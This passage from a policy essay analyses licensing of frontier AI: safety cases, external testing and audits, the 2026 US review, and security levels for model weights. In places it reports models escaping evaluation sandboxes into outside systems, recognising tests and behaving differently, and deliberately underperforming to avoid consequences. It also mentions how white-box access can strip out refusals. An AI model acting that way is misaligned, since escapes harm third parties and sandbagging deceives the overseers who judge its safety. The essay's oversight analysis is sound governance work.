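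Withholding chips would limit the growth of foreign providers but wouldn't affect the chips they already have. An agreement could therefore also bar developers in member countries from renting from unlicensed providers abroad. The authorities could enforce that rule against the developers even if they had no power over the providers.

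## Safety plans and safety cases

An authority can learn from registers and customer checks who is training a model, on which chips and with how much computation, but not whether the model is safe. Both licensing schemes therefore have a level at which the developer must argue that its system is safe, and the authority can reject the argument. ControlAI sets that level at 10^25 FLOP and requires the argument before training. Aguirre sets it by what a model can do and, for most models, requires the argument only before release.

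### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is unacceptable before anyone can judge the case.

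Here is a skeleton for one claim, about a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon. All the figures are invented.

- Claim: over the next year, the model adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that causes major harm.
- Setting: customers use the model on the company's own servers with its safeguards on, and nobody outside the company has the weights.
- Argument: the added risk is roughly the number of serious attempts a year, times the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, times the chance that the model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one.
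- Evidence: an intelligence agency expects 10 attempts a year, 2% of skilled testers get past the safeguards, and experts put the chance that the help is decisive at 1 in 500.

The result is 10 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, below the limit. The skeleton also shows what would overturn the claim. If someone stole the weights and stripped out the safeguards, the 2% would become 100% and the risk would rise to 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. If the experts' estimate were ten times too low, the risk would be 1 in 250, four times the limit.

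Without the argument, the 2% from the tests would mean little, because a reader wouldn't know how many people will try or how useful the help would be to them. Feakins and colleagues find this gap in a published template for AI developers, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

Only one of the three figures in the skeleton comes from testing the model. Safety cases normally combine several kinds of evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists test results, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, records from real use and research into why a model behaves as it does.

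ControlAI defines a safety case more narrowly, as a robust argument for why an AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. That definition suits a case about losing control of a system, but it fits the skeleton poorly because in the skeleton the person using the model does the harm.

### What a developer has to show

In Aguirre's scheme, the requirements for a safety case become stricter as the tier rises. At RT-1, the need for a safety case depends on the model's risk and use, so a regulator could reasonably require one for a tool that designs toxins but not for a chess program.

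At RT-2, every developer needs a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorised level. The 1 in 1,000 in the skeleton is one such bound. Every country where people can use the model has to approve the case, so a worldwide release has to meet the strictest country's standard. Aguirre doesn't define "major harm" or suggest a level.

At RT-3, the developer needs an approved safety and security plan before training. Before release, it also needs a safety case that guarantees the bound. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability that something will happen, plus a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other industries publish numbers like this, such as the average time between failures of a part.

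The developer must also show that an RT-3 system is controllable, secure against hackers, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use, and that it has an off switch nobody can remove. These requirements apply however low the estimated risk is, so a system would still fail if a user could disable the switch. An RT-3 model is therefore unlikely to qualify for release as open weights, because anyone with a copy could edit the switch out.

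Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply some of the guarantees. A developer would build a program and prove that it has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. When Aguirre proposed this in March 2025, people could do it only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so such proofs now look more feasible, but stating the right property is still hard. A proof that a program stops on command wouldn't cover a stolen copy on someone else's machine, and nobody has a formal definition of "aligned with human values" to prove.

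MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states more bluntly that the field doesn't know how to give advanced systems goals compatible with human survival. If that is right, no developer could honestly complete an RT-3 safety case, and the tier would work as a ban until the science improved. Aguirre would probably accept that outcome, since he proposed strict liability partly in the hope that companies won't build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

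ControlAI's training licence asks for a plan. The applicant must present detailed measures for reducing risk that match the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. At that summit, in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

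The Seoul commitments would be a loose licensing standard because each company wrote its own policy. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes current approaches to risk management as divergent and sometimes incompatible. A regulator would have to choose among them or write its own, and ControlAI's brief leaves that choice to a safety board.

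The choice of standard is odd because Andrea Miotti, who later co-wrote ControlAI's main plan, had criticised an early form of these company policies. Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued in *Taking control* that the policies let a company keep building larger models until auditors show that one is already dangerous, and that nobody can enforce them. The training licence answers the second objection, since a regulator can refuse or revoke it. It only partly answers the first, because a plan for handling danger is different from evidence that the danger is low.

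Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, a company would have to give affirmative evidence that a model keeps the risk of extinction below an acceptable level before training it with more than a certain amount of compute, but less than the general cap of 10^24 FLOP. Ideally, the company would prove that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions. Scholefield and colleagues point out that Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments in the meantime.

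Miotti and Wasil reject the companies' tests because nobody has a complete list of dangerous scenarios or reliable ways to measure every dangerous ability. The same gaps would weaken any affirmative case that relies on tests. Their rule could stop all the runs it covers or hardly any, depending on what a regulator accepted as a "broader risk assessment".

| Scheme | Before training | Before release |
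|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, RT-1 | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Aguirre, RT-2 | Registration | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, with independent audits |
| Aguirre, RT-3 | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus an off switch, controllability and other specifications |
| ControlAI | Risk plan with shutdown procedures; safety case for capabilities of concern | Safety case for capabilities of concern |
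| Miotti and Wasil | Affirmative evidence that extinction risk is acceptable | No separate requirement |

ControlAI's safety case appears in both columns because the proposal prohibits developing or deploying a system without one. An applicant for a training licence would presumably have to submit the case with the plan.

### Before training or before release

Companies and lawmakers have mostly tied these duties to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally and only in some cases to models used internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before deployment, and only those that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

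In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case due only at release would have come too late to prevent the testing incident.

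OpenAI has since moved the safety argument to earlier stages of development. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

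The September guidelines also give a fair idea of what a company can establish before a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the documentation must cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert within a set time. The company keeps tamper-proof records of what the model does, and it must have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered flaw could invalidate the safety case.

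An inspector can check nearly all of this, including the off switch, before the model exists. OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a regulator could ask for a demonstration on an older model. If ControlAI's regulator asked every applicant for such a demonstration, it would have some evidence beyond a written commitment that the shutdown procedures in the training licence work.

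The developer can be much less definite about what the finished model will be able to do. Caputo and colleagues think developers can forecast this from the planned compute, data and design well enough to put a model in a preliminary tier. They make exceptions for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for reasoning models, whose abilities also depend on how much computation they use while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the second exception covers much of the frontier.

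The developer would correct its forecast of the model's capability by testing saved copies during training, then the model itself after pre-training and after later training. If a copy proved more capable than expected, the developer would have to add precautions. This suggests that a licensing scheme could grant permission in stages, with the regulator approving a training run up to a forecast level of capability and requiring a new approval to go beyond it.

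It is also easier for an authority to refuse a company before a frontier training run than after it. If the authority refuses beforehand, the company loses a plan and some reserved chips. Afterwards, the company has paid for the whole run and has a finished model that its staff may already want to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, even without a public release. It is unclear from Aguirre's table whether internal use counts. If it doesn't, a company that failed its RT-2 safety case could keep using the model for its own research.

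Feakins and colleagues want a single safety case that starts before development and continues until the company retires the system. They oppose a separate case for each stage because decisions in pre-training affect the risks of every later stage. They also object to cases that start at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that test flights only partly confirm this. They find that much of the work on AI safety cases instead justifies releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer found no problems in it.

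Aguirre's main text goes further than the table by calling for quantitative guarantees before development at the top tier. The table's version for RT-3, which requires a plan first and quantitative guarantees later, seems better because before training the developer would have to calculate those guarantees from a forecast. This version would be closer to what Feakins and colleagues want if the approved plan became the first part of the safety case and the authority could reopen it during the training run.

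### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Caputo and colleagues think how well risk can be estimated depends on the danger. They are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity, where companies already report incidents and experts have long experience of estimating losses. AI will probably cause small cyber harms before large ones, because weak systems are easier to attack than well-defended ones, so estimators can check their models against real events. For loss of control, they think the possible outcomes vary too widely for a useful estimate of severity, so they would use written scenarios instead and assign a system to a tier by how much of a scenario has already come true.

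Statistics alone can't support a very low bound on an AI system's failure rate. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. This method works for a car's brakes, but trials of an AI that might escape its developer's control may not resemble the real situation, because some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Under its guidelines, OpenAI reportedly asks staff to track this.

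A developer can get below the statistical limit by multiplying several larger probabilities, as the skeleton does. But the result is only as reliable as the least reliable factor, and it assumes that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers proportional to the possible error, with larger buffers in higher tiers. In the skeleton, the estimate of 1 in 2,500 is two and a half times better than the limit. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten, the authority should require an estimate of at most 1 in 10,000, and this developer would have to improve its safeguards or lose the licence.

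The numbers can be useful even when the final figure is unreliable. The invented case above is shaky, but a regulator can still see that theft of the weights matters more than a moderate error in the testers' 2%, and can act on that. Aguirre's fixed specifications help too, because an off switch and strong security still offer some protection when the estimate is wrong. Caputo and colleagues see a similar choice between letting a company pick the cheapest measures that meet a risk budget and ordering particular measures regardless of cost. They think ordering particular measures may be better while the science is immature, and give protection of model weights as an example.

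AI companies currently choose their own risk levels. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments should set the authorised level after public deliberation, perhaps using surveys or evidence of the risks that people already accept. Their memo includes an example grid in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance might not. The lower figure is ten times the limit in the skeleton.

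A limit on each model's risk can still allow a large total risk. Suppose an authority licenses 30 models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% in a year and 26% over ten years. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion looks at one company at a time. An international scheme would need either a much lower limit for each model or a ceiling on the total risk, which states would have to divide among their companies. None of the three proposals in the table above includes such a ceiling.

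### Who bears the burden of proof

A critic might say that governments shouldn't make a licence depend on evidence this weak. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues describe, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, rather than developers having to show that it is safe. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take time, and companies could continue training models until the result came in.

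Supporters of safety cases reply that weak evidence is the reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, the uncertainty favours training if the regulator has to prove danger, and waiting if the developer has to prove safety. Miotti and Wasil note that companies in other high-risk industries already have to show that their activities are safe, and argue that with extinction at stake, a government can't wait for harm to appear before responding. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise opposes building any system that could cause extinction before there is "justified confidence in a positive outcome".

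The developer also knows more about the model than the regulator does. It has the training data, the records of failed experiments and the staff who built the model, so it can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. This argument holds even for people who think extinction is unlikely.

I find no good answer to the reply at the top tier, where a mistake may be irreversible.

 

This argument is less convincing at lower tiers. An RT-1 developer whose model could do only limited harm would spend months proving something a regulator could check afterwards, and the public would go without the model in the meantime.

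Putting the burden on the developer also leaves open how much proof is enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. A regulator that insisted on certainty would therefore approve nothing. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The published proposals don't set a standard that requires more than a well-written document but less than certainty, which a scheme would need in order to license some frontier models and refuse others.

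A developer that bears the burden of proof also has a motive to argue only one side. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers collect evidence about risk throughout development when they prepare a safety case properly, so the criticism applies mainly to those written at the end.

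OpenAI's guidelines are meant to counter this bias. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can reportedly veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the contents.

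However, all the people with a veto work for the company. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whichever account is right, an employee who writes a dissent report depends on the company for a job. A licensing authority could still require the report but choose someone outside the company to write it.

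## Testing and audit before deployment

A developer that writes its own safety case usually also runs the tests behind it, so several schemes require outsiders to test the model too. The schemes differ on who the outsiders should be, when they should start, and what should happen if they find a dangerous ability.

### Who tests at which tier

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 table requires audits at its second level, which covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. National authorities conduct the audits in every country where people can use the model. Aguirre requires audits at RT-2, which covers systems strong in two of the three properties. Independent auditors conduct these audits, and national authorities approve their work.

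Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have safety institutes or other public bodies test the model, while accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

| | Future of Life Institute (2023), second level | Aguirre, RT-2 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Early signs of dangerous abilities | Strong in two properties | Training compute |
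| Who tests the model | National authorities | Independent auditors | Safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Access | Black-box and white-box | Black-box and white-box | Grey-box or white-box |
| When | Before release | Before release | During development, at intervals the institutes approve |
| After a bad result | Presumably no release in that country | Presumably no release in that country | Governments ensure that development pauses |

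The first two schemes make the audit a condition of release, so a developer that failed it could still continue training. The treaty goes further by letting the institutes order a pause if they find a problem during training. Governments would have to enforce the pause, however, and a government might hesitate to halt its own leading company.

Both tables mention hands-on outside testing only in a middle tier. At the 2023 table's third level, which starts at 10^26 FLOP or a potential for major harm, the developer submits a risk assessment for national authorities to approve. Aguirre's RT-3 requires a stricter safety case but doesn't list independent audits. Many of today's leading models would probably be in RT-3 because they can work for long periods as agents. The drafters presumably meant each tier to inherit the duties of the one below, but they should say so.

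A governance audit examines the company instead of the model. Scholefield and colleagues take the idea from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends people to nuclear facilities to read procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety, their understanding of the risks, and how the organisation communicates and allocates resources. At an AI company, an auditor might ask whether the night shift knows how to stop a training run. Scholefield and colleagues cite Merlin Stein and co-authors, who think private firms can do these audits under public oversight. Their reasons are that the audits reveal less sensitive information than model tests do, and that other dangerous industries already have standards for them.

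### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers, as an ordinary customer would. White-box access lets the tester examine and change the model's inner workings. Full white-box access includes the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it handles a request), the gradients (which show how small changes to those numbers would affect the answer) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is between the two.

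The difference between black-box and white-box access matters most when a model refuses. If a tester with black-box access asks for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses every time, the tester learns that the safeguards held against those requests, but not whether the model could provide that help. With white-box access, the tester can train the refusals away and ask again. The tester can also use gradients to calculate which changes to a request are likely to help defeat a safeguard, which makes the search for effective wording faster.

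Black-box results indicate what a customer could get from the model, while white-box results indicate what someone who stole its weights could get. For an open-weight release, the white-box results are the important ones, because every user has the weights.

Stein and co-authors propose that private auditors run the standard sets of questions, which involve many tests and little secret information, while public officials with security clearances run the tests of critical risks that need white-box access. Scholefield and colleagues list METR, Apollo Research and Gray Swan AI among the private auditors. Researchers want governments to accredit such auditors, and some hope that competition between them would produce better tests.

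White-box testing also gives more people access to a model's weights. If 30 countries each sent five testers, as the 2023 table might require for a popular model, 150 outsiders would have that access. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes recognise each other's results instead, partly because an institute may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The American and British institutes have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

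Mutual recognition is much harder between rivals. The treaty needs both the United States and China, so Chinese officials would have to accept an American institute's finding that an American model is safe, and vice versa. In early 2025, China didn't yet have an official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Findings from a joint team at the developer's site might be more believable than reports exchanged between institutes.

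### One test cycle

None of these schemes sets out a full testing procedure. The steps below combine their requirements with ordinary testing practice, for a company planning to release a chatbot that can write and run software.

The authority decides which dangers to test for. Scholefield and colleagues list several from earlier work, including hacking, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons, AI development and self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself. The authority should also write down in advance which results would lead it to refuse approval, because setting these criteria fairly will be harder once a finished product is awaiting a decision.

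The company gives testers access to the version it plans to sell, a copy without safeguards, and the tools customers will have. The testers need a well-isolated network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed a testing incident too. An outside laboratory with weaker containment than these companies could cause the harm it was testing for.

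Testers check for dangerous capabilities with cheap tests first, then move to expensive ones if the model does well. For biological weapons, they might start with exam questions, continue with practical laboratory problems, and finish with a trial in which untrained people attempt harmless versions of the steps. For hacking, they can let the model attack a practice network.

Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the score considerably, so testers should try several versions and report the best result. Some developers claim to get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can. That is a reason to have the company's engineers help with the prompts, but not to let them score the results.

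The number of attempts also matters. If a model breaks into a practice network in 2% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A report that gave only the 2% figure would make success sound unlikely, even though an attacker who left the model running overnight would probably get in.

The testers' report describes what they found, how long they had, which methods they tried and what they didn't test. The company should be able to correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to stay confidential, but it shouldn't be able to edit the conclusions.

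The authority can allow the release, refuse it, or allow it with conditions, such as stronger safeguards or a limited group of customers. Under the conditional treaty, the institute can also trigger a pause in development.

A model needs retesting after modification because further training can change its abilities. New tools or more computation per answer can also change them, even though the weights stay the same. If every update needed a new 30-day review, a company that updated its model monthly would always be under review. It would be more practical to repeat the cheap tests after each update and run the full set only if the scores moved or the company added a new kind of tool. The company can't follow either rule for an open-weight model, because other people modify it after release, so testers have to try the likely modifications beforehand.

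### How much a test can prove

Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which would do some of the testing under the treaty, has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

Righetti adds that a model's failure on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, but a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them all may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory.

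An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. On an easy exam, 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones pass. In a much harder trial with untrained people, 70% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones pass. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous, given its result on each test.

| Test | After a pass | After a fail |
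|---|---|---|
| Easy exam | 15% | 1.4% |
| Trial with untrained people | 80% | 3.3% |
| Easy exam, if half the dangerous models hide their ability | 8% | 13% |

The chance is 10% before any test. Failing the exam lowers it to 1.4%, while passing raises it only to 15%, which would hardly persuade a government to stop a valuable product. Passing the trial raises it to 80%. Righetti suggests starting from a trial like this and working backwards to a cheaper test that is still convincing.

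The last row of the table shows what happens if models recognise tests. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly found that leading models could often tell a test from real use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and some behaved better when they noticed. In a few experiments, models that had learned the consequences of a high score deliberately did badly to avoid them. If half the dangerous models did badly on purpose, a model that failed would be slightly more likely to be dangerous than one that passed, because dangerous models would fail more often than harmless ones.

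These experiments don't show that half of all dangerous models would hide their abilities. The true share may be far lower, but an authority can't easily measure it, because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as one that lacks it.

With white-box access, testers can look for internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also train the model briefly on the dangerous task, which makes an ability harder to conceal. Neither method is certain to work, but both are much better than only prompting the model, which is roughly what a black-box tester does.

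How much test results can establish depends on the tier. If a weak model fails an easy test for dangerous capabilities, that can largely settle whether it is safe to deploy. Frontier models tend to pass such tests, so an authority needs harder ones. Results from the harder tests can justify refusing a licence, but granting one also requires the rest of the safety case.

In their proposal for a conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Given the state of testing, the institutes probably couldn't reach either conclusion about many frontier models. Development of those models would stop under the first rule but continue under the second, so negotiators would have to choose one.

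### The US pre-release review

The US government has tried a voluntary version of pre-release testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps select.

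An earlier draft of the executive order called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days should be enough to test a model with exam questions and practice networks, but probably not to run a trial with untrained people. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to evaluate models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that the center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

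The order explicitly doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even so, the law firm DWT (2026) asked whether the government might use the review timeline to impose "soft mandates". Adam Conner answers yes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's case rests mainly on what happened to two companies that summer:

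- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. The company couldn't do so reliably and withdrew them, and the government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again. Reddy also argues that the incentives would make the voluntary framework close to mandatory. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered, and early access for chosen partners has commercial value. A company could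 decline and bet that the government won't escalate, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after the treatment of Anthropic.

These events resemble licensing in that OpenAI waited for approval before a broad release, and Anthropic lost the ability to offer models it had already released. They are weaker evidence about the framework itself, because the administration reportedly finalised it only in early August, after both events. They show that a government with export controls can make a request very hard to refuse, whether or not it has a testing scheme.

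The White House framework differs from the licensing proposals mainly in that outsiders can't see its rules. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged the president to publish them. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that a president could use a secret system to favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access. Conner wants Congress to write the power into law, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

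An international scheme would need those protections even more, since a foreign developer has less reason to trust the official who refuses it approval. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval, which suggests that delay needn't be a great obstacle, although nobody outside the process can tell how much testing took place in that time.

### The auditors due by 31 December

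Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX also promised to let outsiders check their work when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

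On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the year, the White House confirmed in a statement quoted by Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards they would audit against are in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

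It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. Mascellino reports that they will assess whether the controls work. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the job as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the December statement describes it as monitoring model safety. An auditor of controls might check that an alarm sounds when a model tries to leave its test environment. That check is useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, which a red-team tester at RT-2 would try to find out.

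Under the accord, an audit that finds a problem has no fixed consequence. The report goes to the company's own board committee, which is supposed to make sure that someone fixes the problem. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement; President Trump called it morally binding. The company also chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending the company. A licensing authority could remove much of that pressure by assigning the auditor and charging the developer a fee.

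The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. To turn the accord into something like RT-2, a legislature would have to define the tests, require that the results go to a regulator as well as to the board, and let the regulator block a release.

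## Security standards for model weights

A regulator's power to block a release is useful only while the developer alone has the model. Someone who steals the weights of a high-tier model can use it without meeting that tier's requirements, such as registering the training run and writing a safety case. The thief also has no licence for the regulator to revoke and can remove the safeguards that auditors checked.

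Theft also bypasses the compute triggers, because the thief doesn't have to train a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It uses an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model, so $1 million would buy more than 200 billion tokens. Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, a quarter of the number that triggers ControlAI's compute licence.

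RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures |
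|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights, on servers only; guarded data centres; logs of sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; sign-off by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
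| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that protect the weights during use; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely separate network; supervision of everyone with access; strict limits on suppliers; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

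SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the lowest level a licensing authority could reasonably accept for a dangerous model.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying the whole model takes more than six years, even if every other defence has failed.

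RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work without harming legitimate use. That probably depends on what the model is used for. Researchers can run many experiments over a slow connection, but a chatbot that produces a million tokens a second sends out about four megabytes of text a second. A limit that allowed this traffic would also let two terabytes out in under six days.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. An authority could therefore require SL5 measures but couldn't treat them as proof that the weights are safe.

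An authority also should not average a company's scores across different kinds of security. RAND points out that a thief needs only one way in, so strong software defences don't compensate for weak physical security or badly vetted staff.

### What the schemes require

Aguirre lists security duties only for RT-3, in the plan that a national authority approves before training and in the safety case for release. The table of tiers doesn't say how secure the developer has to be. An RT-2 safety case should still consider theft, since it has to bound the risk of major harm, but it is due only at release, months after the weights become worth stealing.

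The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires a security audit of every developer above its single compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compare this to the cybersecurity inspections of American nuclear power plants, and think governments could introduce such audits sooner than much of the rest of the treaty. They also report that several earlier proposals, including Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, have security requirements above a threshold. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't name a security standard, so two accredited auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

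*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) comes closest to naming a security standard for model weights. The second phase of its plan for national regulation covers cyber, physical and personnel security. Companies would first tell the government how they protect the training process and the weights. The rules would then become stricter and more specific as models become more dangerous. Belfield gives RAND's security levels as an example and expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5, but doesn't specify which models need which level.

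None of these three schemes assigns a security level to each tier, so a developer could know its tier and still not know whether it had to protect its weights from criminals or from foreign intelligence services.

### What a level for each tier could look like

Company policies are more specific. METR lists weight security among the common elements of twelve companies' safety policies, and Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that DeepMind's policy recommends SL2 for a model that reaches the first threshold for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and SL4 for one that can automate machine-learning research.

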